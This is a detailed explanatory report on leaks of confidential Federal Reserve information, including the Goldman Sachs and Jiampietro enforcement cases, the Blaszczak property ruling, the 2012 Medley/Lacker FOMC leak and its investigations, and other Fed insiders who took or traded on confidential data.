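She also held that the $50 million Goldman paid to DFS was a loss he had caused. He objected that he had no say in the settlement and that the firm's problems went far beyond him. She answered that a loss can have several causes, and that his conduct was one of those listed in the state's order. A firm's settlement can therefore be used against an employee who had no part in negotiating it, although the regulator must still prove the employee's misconduct separately.

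### What was left for a hearing

To ban Jiampietro, the Fed needed to prove misconduct, a harmful effect or personal gain, and culpability. It had established the first two. Culpability required personal dishonesty, or a willful or continuing disregard for Goldman's safety and soundness. Whang thought the evidence so far might show only poor judgment or negligence. A hearing would also have to settle whether Jiampietro had asked Bansal for the documents, whether he had opened the two surveys, and whether his use of CSI from clients since 2012 was misconduct.

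Jiampietro had hoped to use letters from Goldman's lawyers to show that dozens of colleagues had handled CSI in the same way, but Whang excluded the letters in March 2022. She reasoned in the Federal Reserve Board case that many people doing something wrong does not show whether any of them knew it was wrong. He could still offer evidence that Goldman had never trained him. He could also argue that the Fed had singled him out, but only if he could show an improper motive such as race or bad faith.

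The Board approved Jiampietro's settlement on March 31, so the hearing never produced a decision. The consent order found that he had used and disclosed CSI without authorization and "failed to address" a subordinate's misuse of it, according to RegReport's *Fed bars former Goldman Sachs employee over disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2022).

The Fed never imposed the $337,500 penalty. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) listed only an order of prohibition in its record of the week's actions, and it announced that the ban ended the proceedings. This bargain is slightly surprising, because Whang had already found that the Fed met the legal test for a fine, leaving only the amount to decide, whereas the ban still depended on proving culpability. Perhaps the Fed cared more about keeping Jiampietro out of banking, and he cared more about avoiding a hearing at which Bansal might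 testify.

The settlement also limits the value of Whang's holdings as precedent. An administrative law judge recommends a decision to the Board, which makes the final one. Because the case settled, the Board never had to say whether it agreed with her.

### Are a regulator's secrets government property?

The criminal case rested on the idea that the Fed's confidential information was something Gross and Bansal could steal. In December 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected a similar theory in *USA v. Blaszczak*. David Blaszczak had worked for the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid before becoming a consultant to hedge funds. Between 2009 and 2014 Christopher Worrall, an employee at the agency, told him about planned changes to what it would pay for certain treatments. Blaszczak passed this on to the funds, which bet against companies that stood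 to lose from the changes.

A jury acquitted Blaszczak, Worrall and two fund partners of the usual insider-trading charge, but convicted all four of wire fraud and of converting government property under section 641, the statute under which Gross and Bansal had pleaded guilty. The fraud charges required a scheme to obtain "money or property", while section 641 required a "thing of value", as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *United States v. Blaszczak Continues to Reshape Insider Trading Law* (2023) explains. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the convictions two to one.

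In 2020, the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States*, a case about New Jersey officials who had closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor for not endorsing the governor. The Court threw out their fraud convictions because they had misused regulatory power without trying to obtain property. The Justice Department then concluded that confidential government information must typically have economic value to the agency itself to count as property, and it stopped defending the fraud and theft convictions in Blaszczak's case.

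The Second Circuit agreed, again by two votes to one. It reasoned that the Medicare agency does not sell information, that the agency can still adopt, change or drop its plan after a leak, and that the leak takes no money directly from the government. The Supreme Court had treated the *Wall Street Journal*'s unpublished columns as property in 1987, but the Second Circuit distinguished that case because gathering and selling information is the newspaper's business.

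Judge Richard Sullivan dissented, arguing that the right to keep others out is central to owning anything, and that the agency had lost exclusive use of its information just as the newspaper had. He also asked why the law should protect a manufacturer's confidential costs for a medical device but not the government's confidential payment rate for the same device. This is a good objection to the majority's policy, but a manufacturer can lose sales when a competitor learns its costs, a harm the agency doesn't face.

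CSI looks more like the payment rates than the newspaper's columns, because the Fed does not sell examination frameworks and could still finish, change or abandon the draft that Goldman used. Fed rules call CSI the Board's property, but an agency's label would probably not settle what a criminal statute means.

The case of a woman named Aytes is closer than Blaszczak's. She took paper and electronic documents from the FDIC containing plans for liquidating four banks in a crisis. A jury found her guilty under section 641 in 2018, but the trial judge acquitted her. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the appeal in April 2021 because the Justice Department saw no meaningful difference between her case and Blaszczak's. If plans for liquidating a bank do not qualify under section 641, it is hard to see why a survey about model risk would.

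The best counterargument comes from a 1979 case that the Second Circuit left standing, in which a drug dealer tried to buy the names of government informants. The court said such information has inherent value to law enforcement, because a leak lets suspects hide evidence and endangers people. An examiner's request list is a little similar, since a bank that sees it early can fix or hide problems before the examination. But a court would have to accept that examining banks is more like investigating crimes than like setting payment rates. I doubt prosecutors would be confident of persuading it, especially after they abandoned the FDIC case.

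Prosecutors could still bring some criminal charges, because federal law separately forbids conspiring to defraud the United States or one of its agencies. That crime does not require a theft of property, and the Second Circuit sent two conspiracy counts back for a possible retrial on that basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision to Limit the Reach of Federal* (2023) pointed out that Congress could also close the gap by widening the fraud statutes or passing a law aimed at insider trading.

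The ruling did not affect the Fed's administrative powers, which were the basis for the cases against Jiampietro and Goldman. Those powers apply to people connected to banking companies, including Jiampietro, who worked for a subsidiary of one. Gross, however, worked for the Fed, and his ban came through his plea and conviction. Without a criminal case, he might have been harder to ban than the people who received the documents he leaked.

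A court could more easily treat an AI developer's confidential research as property than it could an examiner's working papers, because the developer is a private company that sells products built on that research.

### What the penalties deter

| | Criminal outcome | Money | Limits on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Misdemeanor; probation and community service | $2,000 | Barred from insured banks and their holding companies |
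| Bansal | Misdemeanor; probation and community service | $5,000 | Permanent ban from banking |
| Jiampietro | None | None; the Fed had sought $337,500 | Permanent ban from banking |
| Goldman | None | $86.3 million | Three years without certain advisory work; Fed-ordered controls until 2021 |

Goldman paid more than 12,000 times as much as Gross and Bansal combined, but the gap is much smaller relative to what each could afford. Goldman reported net earnings of about $6.1 billion for 2015, so its two penalties came to roughly five days' profit. Goldman also spent more than $7 million on legal fees and other costs.

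For the individuals, the main penalty was losing their careers. A ban should matter far more than a $5,000 fine to an examiner in his twenties or thirties who hopes to earn a banker's salary. It would matter less to someone close to retirement or planning to work outside banking. And it deters only people who expect to be caught. Bansal sent the documents through his work email and circulated one on a conference call, which suggests he gave little thought to the risk.

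The penalties on Goldman gave banks a reason to train their staff and check where documents come from. They may also have tempted firms that find leaked files to delete them and say nothing, because Goldman reported the leak itself, dismissed both men within about a week, and still paid $86.3 million. The Fed noted in its order that Goldman had come forward but did not say whether this had reduced the penalty, so other firms could not tell how much reporting a leak would help them.

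## How did the Fed's September 2012 deliberations reach clients of Medley Global Advisors?

On October 3, 2012, Regina Schleiger, an analyst at Medley Global Advisors, sent clients a report on the FOMC's private debate, a day before the Fed published the minutes. She had spoken by phone the previous day with Jeffrey Lacker, the president of the Richmond Fed. When she brought up a confidential detail, he neither refused to comment nor ended the call. He admitted this publicly in April 2017 and resigned. Investigators never named the person who first gave her the detail, and prosecutors charged no one.

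### What the Committee decided and what it kept secret

In August 2012 the US unemployment rate was 8.1%. The FOMC had already cut its short-term interest rate almost to zero, so it was buying bonds to bring down long-term rates as well. On September 13 it voted 11 to 1 to buy $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of home loans) every month until the job market improved substantially. It also continued an older program, Operation Twist, until the end of the year, buying about $45 billion of long-term Treasury securities a month with money from selling short-term ones. Lacker cast the dissenting vote, and he dissented again in October for the same reasons, according to a statement from the Richmond Fed (2012).

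The Committee announced all this the same day, but not what would happen in January, after Operation Twist ended, or how seriously it was considering changing its promise about interest rates. It had said it expected to keep its short-term rate near zero until at least mid-2015. Some officials wanted to replace that date with a threshold, such as a promise not to raise rates until unemployment fell below a certain level.

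Before each meeting, staff draft several versions of the Committee's possible statement, ranging from the least stimulus to the most, and put them in a Class I document called Tealbook Book B. According to an internal review that the Federal Reserve completed in March 2013, staff distributed options with no unemployment threshold on September 4, sent out the first version with a 6.5% threshold on September 6, and circulated the finished book in the early hours of September 7. So no one outside the small group of drafters could have learned of the 6.5% figure before September 6.

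### From a newspaper article to a client report

The first disclosures appeared on September 28 in a front-page *Wall Street Journal* article by Jon Hilsenrath, "How Bernanke Pulled the Fed His Way", based on interviews with more than a dozen people involved in the decision. Hilsenrath reported that Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, had telephoned hesitant colleagues on nights and weekends to win them over. He also reported that the meeting papers had listed four options, and that staff had concluded in a memo that the Fed could buy bonds on a large scale for a couple of years without disturbing markets. Two Reserve Bank presidents, Narayana Kocherlakota of Minneapolis and Charles Evans of Chicago, had failed to get agreement on thresholds.

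Bernanke wrote to his colleagues that day. He thought much of the article was fine, since several officials had explained their own views. But he said other items, including the specific options and the staff research, "seemed clearly in violation of our guidelines".

Lacker spoke with Schleiger by phone four days later, on October 2, according to a timeline in The Fiscal Times. On October 3 Medley sent out her report, titled "Fed: December Bound". She predicted what the next day's minutes would contain and forecast that the Committee would start buying more Treasury securities as early as December. The Fed published the minutes at 2 p.m. on October 4. Bernanke wrote to his colleagues again that day, saying that many of them were "deeply troubled" by the report and that he had ordered a review.

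### What Medley's clients learned early

Some of what Schleiger wrote was already in the *Journal*, and some was due to become public within a day, but her most valuable claims were in neither group.

| Claim in Medley's report | Already in the *Journal*? | In the minutes? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed would probably buy about $45 billion of Treasuries a month after Operation Twist | Partly: a "strong possibility" of more Treasury purchases | No | The Committee announced this in December |
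| One draft option had a 6.5% unemployment threshold | No: only that officials had failed to agree on thresholds | The debate, but not the number | The Committee adopted 6.5% in December |
| Officials disagreed intensely about whether bond buying worked | Partly | Yes | |
| A staff paper found that the market could absorb the purchases | Yes | Not in the summary of the staff's presentation | |
| Staff worked on the options until after midnight | No | No | The internal review's dates fit this |

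The Fed's reviewers noted that many of the report's details repeated Hilsenrath's article, were wrong or speculative, or described procedures that Fed watchers already knew. But they thought its detailed description of one policy option suggested that someone had given Schleiger confidential information independently of the *Journal*. They probably meant the option with the 6.5% threshold, because their chronology traces when that number first appeared in the drafts.

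The number mattered because on December 12 the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and inflation remained under control. Schleiger had called the September draft a "trial balloon" but had also predicted that the Committee would agree on numbers "before too long".

The December bond purchases were the headline of her report. ProPublica, the nonprofit news organization that first revealed the leak, pointed out that this forecast was accurate and did not appear in the minutes, but it may not have told clients much that was new. The New York Fed surveys the large banks and brokers that trade with it before each FOMC meeting. In October, the median respondent expected the Fed to be buying $45 billion of Treasuries and $40 billion of mortgage securities a month after its December meeting, and so did the respondents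 at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They answered after Medley's report and the minutes had come out, so the survey cannot show exactly what they believed on October 3. But one newsletter is unlikely to have brought so many of them to the same numbers within three weeks. A simpler explanation is that they expected the Fed to continue at its current pace.

A client who trusted the report could have bought Treasury notes on October 3, since more Fed buying should push their prices up, but that trade would have lost money at first. ProPublica reported that the yield on the ten-year note rose from 1.62% to 1.72% around the release of the minutes. A rise of that size takes about 0.9% off the note's price, so a client who had bought $100 million of the notes would have been down about $900,000. Part of the rise probably came from the government's report on October 5 that unemployment had unexpectedly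 fallen to 7.8%. A client who paid more attention to Schleiger's warning of an "intense debate" might have sold Treasuries instead, and made money.

The threshold was more useful for a longer-term bet. Kocherlakota had publicly suggested keeping rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5%, and Evans had proposed 7%. A lower threshold would keep rates near zero for longer. A client who learned that the staff had put 6.5% into a draft could have used futures on short-term interest rates to bet against anyone who expected 5.5% or 7%. There is no public evidence that any client did.

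### How a policy-intelligence firm assembles a report

According to Bloomberg's *New Fed Documents Raise Questions Over How 2012 Leak Was Handled*, Medley was a policy-intelligence firm owned by the FT Group, the owner of the *Financial Times*, and Medley's subscribers were mainly investment fund managers. Because fund managers can read the Fed's public statements for free, a firm like Medley has to offer a better interpretation of those statements or information they don't contain.

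"December Bound" combines public information with confidential details. Schleiger drew on speeches, including Bernanke's in August and Kocherlakota's on his proposed threshold, and repeated some of Hilsenrath's reporting. She explained how staff write and circulate the policy options, a process that current and former Fed employees had already mostly described in public. She added a few items from inside the September meeting and its papers, and a forecast that connected this material. Much of the report was public or guesswork, but a reader could not easily tell which parts, and the genuine inside details made the rest more believable.

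An analyst gets such details by talking to many people, usually about other subjects. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, met Schleiger in June 2012 to hear Schleiger's views on international developments, as Yellen (2015) told Congress after becoming chair. The Fed can use such meetings to learn what analysts are hearing from investors and foreign officials, and the analyst gets to know officials she can call again. According to Bloomberg, the inspector general's investigators later found that both Schleiger and Hilsenrath had numerous contacts with FOMC members and senior staff.

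An outsider can assemble a confidential account from several officials without any of them revealing much. One official might explain his own view of thresholds, another might mention how late the staff were working, and a third might correct a number he is asked about. Each may believe that he has stayed within the rules. Bernanke addressed this problem in his September 28 memo, which asked colleagues to be particularly careful with reporters who were interviewing many of them "in order to piece together a narrative".

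When the FOMC met on October 23 and 24, 2012, Bernanke told the Committee that the leaks were "probably unintentional", because "very good reporters" were talking to "lots and lots of people", according to Fox Business' *Possible Fed Leaks Prompted Warning From Bernanke in 2012*. He also said they were damaging the Committee's reputation and credibility. The Fed later told ProPublica that about nine pages of transcripts from four meetings, between October 2012 and March 2013, dealt with the leaks. It refused to release those pages early but has since published the transcripts on its usual five-year schedule.

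I think his explanation fits the newspaper better than it fits Medley. Hilsenrath's sources could expect what they told him to reach everyone at the same time. An official who talks to Medley has less excuse for being surprised, because the firm exists to give paying investors information before other people have it.

### Confirming a secret by staying on the line

Lacker later said that Schleiger brought up the confidential detail herself. Even if she did, an analyst with a rumor does not know whether it is true, and his reaction gave her evidence about that.

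Suppose Schleiger thought her information was 60% likely to be right. Suppose also that an official who knew it was wrong would let it pass without objection 25% of the time, while an official who knew it was right would do so 90% of the time. If an official lets it pass, her confidence should rise to about 84%. If a second official independently does the same, it should rise to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but an analyst can become confident enough to publish a rumor in this way even though no official has said it is true.

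Hanging up would not necessarily have solved the problem, because an official who ends the call only when the analyst is right confirms the information just as clearly. The reliable defense is to always refuse to discuss nonpublic details, true or false, so that the analyst can't learn anything from a refusal. Officials probably find this hard because they like to correct mistakes, and an official who has just corrected two wrong details can't easily go quiet on the third.

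Lacker could also have told the Fed that Schleiger had the information. He and Schleiger spoke a day before she published and two days before the minutes were due, so the Fed could have considered releasing the minutes early. In April 2013, after an employee accidentally emailed a set of minutes to 154 people, including congressional staff and people at banks, the Fed released them early, the next morning. An early release in October 2012 would have removed most of the advantage Medley's clients had from knowing what the minutes would contain, but not the advantage from knowing the 6.5% figure, which the minutes left out.

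### The Fed investigates itself

Under the Fed's rules at the time, the FOMC's secretary and general counsel first reviewed any suspected leak, and the general counsel then decided whether to ask the inspector general for a full investigation. In 2012 the secretary was William English and the general counsel was Scott Alvarez. Both had attended the September meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012), so they were investigating a group that included themselves, the chairman and the other policymakers they worked for.

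Their review was broad but not very forceful. They and their staff contacted more than 300 people, and sent 114 of them a questionnaire about any contact with Medley or the *Journal* between June 1 and October 3. They interviewed 60, including every governor and every Reserve Bank president. They asked people to hand over emails, notes and telephone logs, but relied on "voluntary compliance" and "honest disclosure". They did not try to contact two people whose names the Fed has blacked out, apparently Hilsenrath and Schleiger.

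A method like this can work if the leaker made an innocent mistake and is willing to say so, but it is weak against someone who is embarrassed or frightened. Lacker did not give a full account of his call when he was interviewed in December 2012, and reports differ on how much he left out. According to Bloomberg, he did not disclose the contact at all. The South China Morning Post's *Fed official quits early after taking blame for leak in 2012* reported only that his account of the conversation was incomplete. The second version fits better with Virginia Business' *Richmond Fed president resigns* (2017), which reported that he did not fully disclose the details until 2015. If the second version is right, the Fed's lawyers may have known that a Reserve Bank president had talked to Schleiger the day before her report, without learning what they discussed.

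Alvarez and English finished their review on March 14, 2013, without identifying a source. According to Fox Business, they concluded that the *Journal* article came from thorough reporting, not a leak, though Bernanke had at first thought that parts of it clearly broke the guidelines. The Fed has published the review but blacked out its detailed findings, including those on Medley, so outsiders cannot check how the two men reached their conclusions.

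By then the Fed's inspector general had started a separate investigation, after one of its officers received an anonymous tip in February 2013. Its investigators found that Schleiger and Hilsenrath had spoken to many people at the Fed, but could not establish who had leaked. In internal memos they partly blamed senior Fed officials for this failure, complaining that nobody had reported the leaks to them promptly and that officials had been uncooperative about interview notes and access to staff. The Fed had also refused to give them the final report of the internal review, saying it contained FOMC information they were "not entitled to receive".

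Alvarez and English told Bloomberg that they had cooperated fully and that the inspector general had broader powers than they did. Some of the complaints are hard to assess because the Fed blacked out so much of the memos. The complaint about late notice is only partly convincing, since the anonymous tip arrived before the internal review was finished. The refusal to share the final report is more troubling, even though it followed the Fed's rules at the time. Bernanke or the Committee could have authorized its release, and the documents do not show whether anyone asked them to. The inspector general's office could have used its powers more aggressively, but it was trying to find a leaker without seeing what the Fed's lawyers had already learned.

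### Congress and the prosecutors

The inspector general closed the case on December 1, 2014. ProPublica's article about the leak was online by the end of that day, more than two years after Medley's report. Until then, the Fed had not told the public that there was anything to investigate.

Congress reacted quickly. On February 5, 2015, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings, both Democrats, wrote to Alvarez to ask about his review (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren and Cummings Request Information on Fed Investigation into Leak*, 2015). Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee pressed harder. In March, the committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, wrote to Yellen that the Fed had dropped its inquiry at the request of several FOMC members (CNN, 2015). He did not explain how he knew. His claim is hard to reconcile with a review that included 60 interviews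 and ended in an 81-page report, unless he meant that the Fed's lawyers had chosen not to take the matter further.

The inspector general reopened the case on March 4, 2015, this time as a criminal investigation, according to Reuters' *Congressman says criminal probe opened into 2012 Fed leak* (2015). Pressure from Congress may have helped, but investigators also had new evidence. Bloomberg found that investigators had written to the FBI about an anonymous letter accusing someone at the Fed of passing the Committee's secrets to Medley and other companies before the Committee had reached its decision at the September meeting. The Fed blacked out the name or description of the person accused.

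Yellen gave Congress some of what it wanted in a letter of May 4, agreeing to supply the names of Fed employees who had been in contact with Medley if lawmakers kept them confidential. The only name she made public was her own. She wrote that she had met Schleiger on June 11, 2012, and had conveyed no confidential information, and that nothing Medley reported about the September meeting could have come from a conversation in June. The dates of the drafts support her on the most sensitive item, the 6.5% threshold, which the staff did not put into a draft until September.

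That did not satisfy Hensarling or his colleague Sean Duffy, who had called Alvarez's review "inadequate", according to The Bond Buyer's *Yellen Says Justice Department Investigating 2012 FOMC Leak*. The committee subpoenaed the Fed's records. Yellen withheld some because of the criminal investigation, and the two Republicans accused the Fed of "willful obstruction", the Washington Examiner's *Republicans accuse Fed of ‘willful obstruction’ of leak investigation* reported. Both sides had a reasonable argument. Releasing witnesses' accounts could have helped a suspect prepare a story, but the Fed had had more than two years to find the leaker itself and had failed.

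By then the FBI and federal prosecutors in Manhattan were involved, along with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures markets where traders can bet cheaply on interest rates. Since 2010, federal law has forbidden government employees to pass on market-moving secrets for personal gain to help someone trade futures. That charge would have been difficult to bring against Lacker. Nobody has publicly alleged that he gained anything from the call or wanted to help Medley's clients trade.

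| Inquiry | Dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC secretary and general counsel | October 2012 to March 2013 | Identified no source |
| Inspector general, first investigation | February 2013 to December 2014 | Closed without identifying a leaker |
| Inspector general, second investigation, with the FBI and prosecutors | March 2015 to 2017 | Closed after Lacker's resignation; no charges |
| CFTC | After December 2014 | No charges |
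| House Financial Services Committee | From early 2015 | Received names in confidence; the Fed withheld some records |

Bloomberg reported that nobody had accused Medley, the *Journal* or their employees of wrongdoing. Goldman Sachs, by comparison, paid $86.3 million over its leak. The Fed and New York State both had supervisory powers over Goldman, which owned a bank, but not over a research firm like Medley.

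### What Lacker admitted

Lacker resigned on April 4, 2017, effective immediately, about six months before his planned retirement in October (Fortune, *Richmond Fed’s Jeffrey Lacker Is Resigning Over Leaks With Medley Analyst*, 2017). His lawyer released a statement in which Lacker described the call.

Equitable Growth's *Lacker's resignation raises big question about the real Fed leaker* quotes Lacker as saying that Schleiger had introduced "an important non-public detail about one of the policy options". He said he should have declined to comment and perhaps ended the call, but he let the interview continue without telling her that he could not discuss the matter. The detail appeared in Medley's report the next day.

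He also admitted that he had not told the FOMC that an analyst had confidential information or given the internal review a full account of the call. According to the Press Herald, he admitted realizing after the report came out that she could have taken his response as confirmation. He said that he had "crossed the line to confirming information that should have remained confidential".

Lacker did not admit to being Schleiger's first source, nor did he name anyone else who might have supplied the detail. He did not say that he had volunteered it or meant to confirm it. In the passages that newspapers quoted, he did not specify the detail, although the 6.5% threshold is the obvious candidate. His wording leaves some doubt about what he did on the call. "I did not refuse" suggests that he stayed silent or changed the subject, while "confirming" could mean something more active.

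### Was Lacker the leak?

Many people took Lacker's resignation as the explanation for how the information reached Medley's clients. Warren and Cummings (2017), in *Statement from Senator Warren and Ranking Member Cummings on Resignation*, wrote that Lacker had admitted leaking sensitive information about the Fed's stimulus plans. There is a good case for calling what he did a leak. Schleiger spoke to him the day before she published, so she may well have been checking her information, and she might have left the detail out if he had refused to discuss it. He also knew better than almost anyone how sensitive the policy options were. If a leak is any act that gives an outsider new confidential information, then confirming a rumor counts, because the outsider learns that the rumor is true.

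Other observers thought the Fed had not found the main leaker. Pedro Nicolaci da Costa, a journalist whose article Equitable Growth excerpted, argued that the actual leaker was still unknown, and Naked Capitalism (2017), a blog critical of the Fed, doubted that investigators had come close to learning the full story. Business Insider's *The Fed's leak is giving ammunition to its harshest critics* described the first source as another top official. That goes further than Lacker's statement, and more than a hundred people below the top rank could have seen the options or heard about them.

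Lacker's own word is the best direct evidence for an earlier source, though he had an obvious reason to play down his role and had already given one incomplete account. But other evidence supports his claim. Schleiger wrote confidently about what "the leadership" thought of the threshold and how it hoped to use the debate. Lacker had dissented at every meeting that year, so he was not an obvious person to ask about the private thinking of Bernanke and his allies. The anonymous letter also alleged leaks to Medley before the September decision, weeks before Lacker's call, although nobody has shown that the letter was accurate.

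A third possibility is that Schleiger was partly guessing. Evans wanted a 7% threshold and Kocherlakota 5.5%, so 6.5% was a natural number to try out on an official. If she presented a guess as a fact and Lacker did not dispute it, his silence may have been the whole leak. I think this is less likely, because she also described where in the staff's papers the proposal appeared and linked it to Kocherlakota's input, which is a lot to guess correctly. It seems most probable that someone else gave her the information, perhaps in pieces and perhaps without realizing it, and that Lacker made her confident enough to use it.

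If that is right, the Fed lost a Reserve Bank president without finding the person who first told Schleiger, and that person could have stayed in the job for years afterward. Investigators never identified the *Journal*'s sources for the confidential material either.

### A leak without a change of jobs

Lacker had led the Richmond Fed for more than eight years when he spoke to Schleiger, and he stayed in the post for more than four years afterward. No investigator has publicly alleged that Medley paid him, offered him a job or had any prospect of hiring him. In the 2014 leak, by contrast, Rohit Bansal's move to Goldman Sachs was central.

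According to ProPublica, the Fed adopted its procedure for reviewing leaks in January 2011, after critics complained that former officials had unusual access to the Fed and were selling what they learned to clients. The Medley case involved a more ordinary practice, in which officials talk to outsiders as part of their work and some of those outsiders sell what they hear. Even a lifetime ban on working for Medley or any of its clients would not have stopped Lacker from talking to Schleiger.

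## What other Fed insiders have taken or passed on confidential information?

At least nine other people have taken, used or passed on confidential Fed information since the 1960s. Several printed or copied documents just before leaving the Fed. One traded in the shares of banks he supervised, and another received a prison sentence for lying about sharing information with people prosecutors called Chinese intelligence operatives. In six of the eleven cases, counting the Goldman Sachs and Medley leaks, someone was leaving the Fed or had already left, but only two clearly involve a move to a financial firm.

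### Employees who took files as they left

Jeffrey Cho was a senior supervision analyst at the Chicago Fed, where he could see confidential data about the health of some US financial institutions. When he started in March 2011, he signed a code of conduct that barred him from taking any of the Reserve Bank's material with him when he left.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with Cho, he printed confidential papers in March 2015 while interviewing with one company. He printed one confidential document on May 7 and accepted a job at a different, unnamed company on May 12. He printed 31 more on May 18 and another three on May 26, the day he resigned, and took all 35 of the May documents home.

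FBI agents interviewed Cho on June 1, six days after he resigned. He admitted printing the documents but said he had left them at the Fed. Then he went home and shredded most of them. On June 5 he admitted this and gave the FBI four intact documents and a bag of shreds.

A former senior analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft, a plea that barred him from working for US financial institutions for at least ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Pleads Guilty*. Law360's *Ex-Fed Analyst Avoids Prison In Theft Of Classified Docs* reported that he received probation and six months of home confinement.

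The timing suggests that Cho wanted the papers for his next job. But prosecutors did not allege in the plea agreement that he gave them to either company, and they did not identify either as a bank. They also did not explain how the Fed caught him. Printer records are a good guess, since the agreement lists exact numbers of documents for each day and the FBI arrived quickly.

Four years earlier, Brian McCarthy had taken files from the same Reserve Bank, where he supervised about seven people in a statistics group. On his last day, October 5, 2011, he tried to copy about 300 files to a personal thumb drive and succeeded with 71. They included data on the Reserve Bank's credit risk. McCarthy took steps to hide the copying, but the bank's security systems detected it and the bank called the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Supervisor Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential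 Computer Files*.

Those systems may not have been as good as this suggests. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), McCarthy also admitted copying confidential files to his home computers and external drives between July 2009 and January 2011. Nothing in the agreement suggests anyone noticed at the time. The Reserve Bank's staff spent more than a year working out what he had taken, and he agreed to repay the $26,400 cost.

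In February 2014, during his last week as a lead programmer at the Kansas City Fed, Hamid Reza Tahmasebi emailed sensitive information to his personal accounts and uploaded software code to his own Google Drive. The code belonged to the Treasury Department, for which the Fed acts as banker. The Fed had to review the code to make sure its systems were still secure, and the government put the total cost of the Fed's response at $246,433, about 35 times the combined fines of Gross and Bansal. Tahmasebi agreed to repay the Fed, and both sides recommended five years of probation, according to Dissent (2015), in *Former Programmer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Software Code from Federal Reserve Bank*.

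In 2019 the Board of Governors told its employee Venkatesh Rao that his work was unsatisfactory, and he decided to leave. Over five weekend days that November, he entered the Board's building in Washington about 16 times and printed more than 50 restricted documents at his workstation. Printing got around the Board's limits on emailing and electronically copying such files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of Federal Reserve Board Pleads Guilty to Theft* (2021).

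The documents contained information the Board used to stress-test banks. A bank that knew exactly how the Fed estimated losses could shift money into assets whose risks the Fed underestimated, and pass the test without becoming safer.

Nobody has proved that Rao acted out of a grievance, though that is the obvious guess. American Banker's *Ex-Fed employee admits to stealing bank stress-test data* reports that court records do not show what he meant to do with the documents or whether anyone else received them. His lawyer told Reuters that Rao had written the materials himself and took them home "because he wanted to have them", Stempel reported. His sixteen weekend visits look furtive, but a man of about 65 might also have made them to collect his life's work without permission.

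In all four cases, the official accounts name no outsider who received the material. Rao and Tahmasebi pleaded guilty to stealing government property. The Second Circuit's 2022 ruling has made that kind of charge harder to bring in New York, but it does not bind courts in Maryland or Missouri, where they pleaded. Prosecutors in Chicago instead used a law against stealing from banks, on the basis that a Reserve Bank is a bank. That charge also requires the stolen item to be property, so a court that agreed with the Second Circuit might question it too.

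### An examiner who traded on his own banks

Robert Brian Thompson profited from confidential information without the help of an outside firm. He joined the Richmond Fed in 2004 and became an examiner and senior manager, according to Virginia Business' *Ex-Richmond Fed examiner pleads guilty to insider trading* (2024). Banking Dive reported that his job gave him access to banks' stress-test results and unreleased earnings.

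Between October 2020 and February 2024, he made 69 trades in seven publicly traded financial institutions, earning a profit of $771,678, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond Pleads Guilty*. He had to disclose any bank shares he held on a form each year, and from 2020 to 2024 he declared that he had no assets.

Thompson made most of the money on two trades described in a complaint by the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator. In October 2023 he saw a bank's good results before they were public, bought $678,000 of its stock hours before the announcement, and made $79,346. In January 2024 he learned that another bank was about to report unexpected loan losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Two days before the announcement he bought thousands of put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and made $505,527.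 His other trades made about $187,000 in total.

The SEC's investigators analyzed Thompson's trading with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US stocks and options. The SEC did not say which trade they noticed first, but a large bet against a bank just before bad news is easy to spot, especially when the buyer works for the bank's regulator. If Thompson had stuck to smaller trades, he might have continued for longer.

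He pleaded guilty to insider trading and making false statements, and a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison. Part of the hearing was about whether he deserved a harsher sentence than other first-time offenders because he was a regulator, according to WTVR's *'How big is your house?' Judge asks while sentencing ex-Fed worker* (2025). He also forfeited his profits, which covered the repayment and interest he owed the SEC (2025).

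Cho took documents about several institutions and stayed out of prison, partly because federal sentencing guidelines depend heavily on money. In Thompson's case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) started from an offense level of 8 and added 14 levels for the sum involved. Cho's agreement started from 6 and added 4 for the $34,609 of staff time that the Chicago Fed spent investigating him. Both agreements added 2 levels for abuse of trust. So the guidelines measured the harm Cho did by the cost of the investigation, and gave no separate weight to the banks' loss of confidentiality.

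### Leaks to brokerages

Robert Rough served on the New York Fed's nine-member board of directors from 1982 to 1984, while he was president of a small bank in New Jersey. Reserve Bank directors recommend changes to the discount rate, the interest rate the Fed charges banks for loans. The Board of Governors decides whether to make those changes, and at the time it told the Reserve Banks its decisions before it told the public.

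Rough admitted regularly giving advance word about the discount rate to Bevill, Bresler & Schulman, a government bond brokerage. According to the indictment, he once called the firm from the New York Fed's board room immediately after a meeting. The indictment also alleged that the firm made millions of dollars on some of his tips and gave him a $47,000 loan with no repayment schedule (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Federal Reserve Official Is Indicted on Charges He Leaked Interest Rate Data*, 1988).

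Prosecutors learned about Rough because the brokerage was cheating its customers. Its former president went on trial for fraud in 1987, and the allegations against Rough came out during the trial, at least two years after his leaks ended. He was the first Fed official in the system's 75-year history to be indicted for misconduct. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison and 200 hours of community service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Fed Banker Director Sentenced* (1989).

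According to Mihm (2014), *The Fed's Reserve About Leaks*, the Fed responded by withholding other Reserve Banks' recommendations from directors until the Board announced its decision. This was sensible because most of the directors did not need the information to do their jobs.

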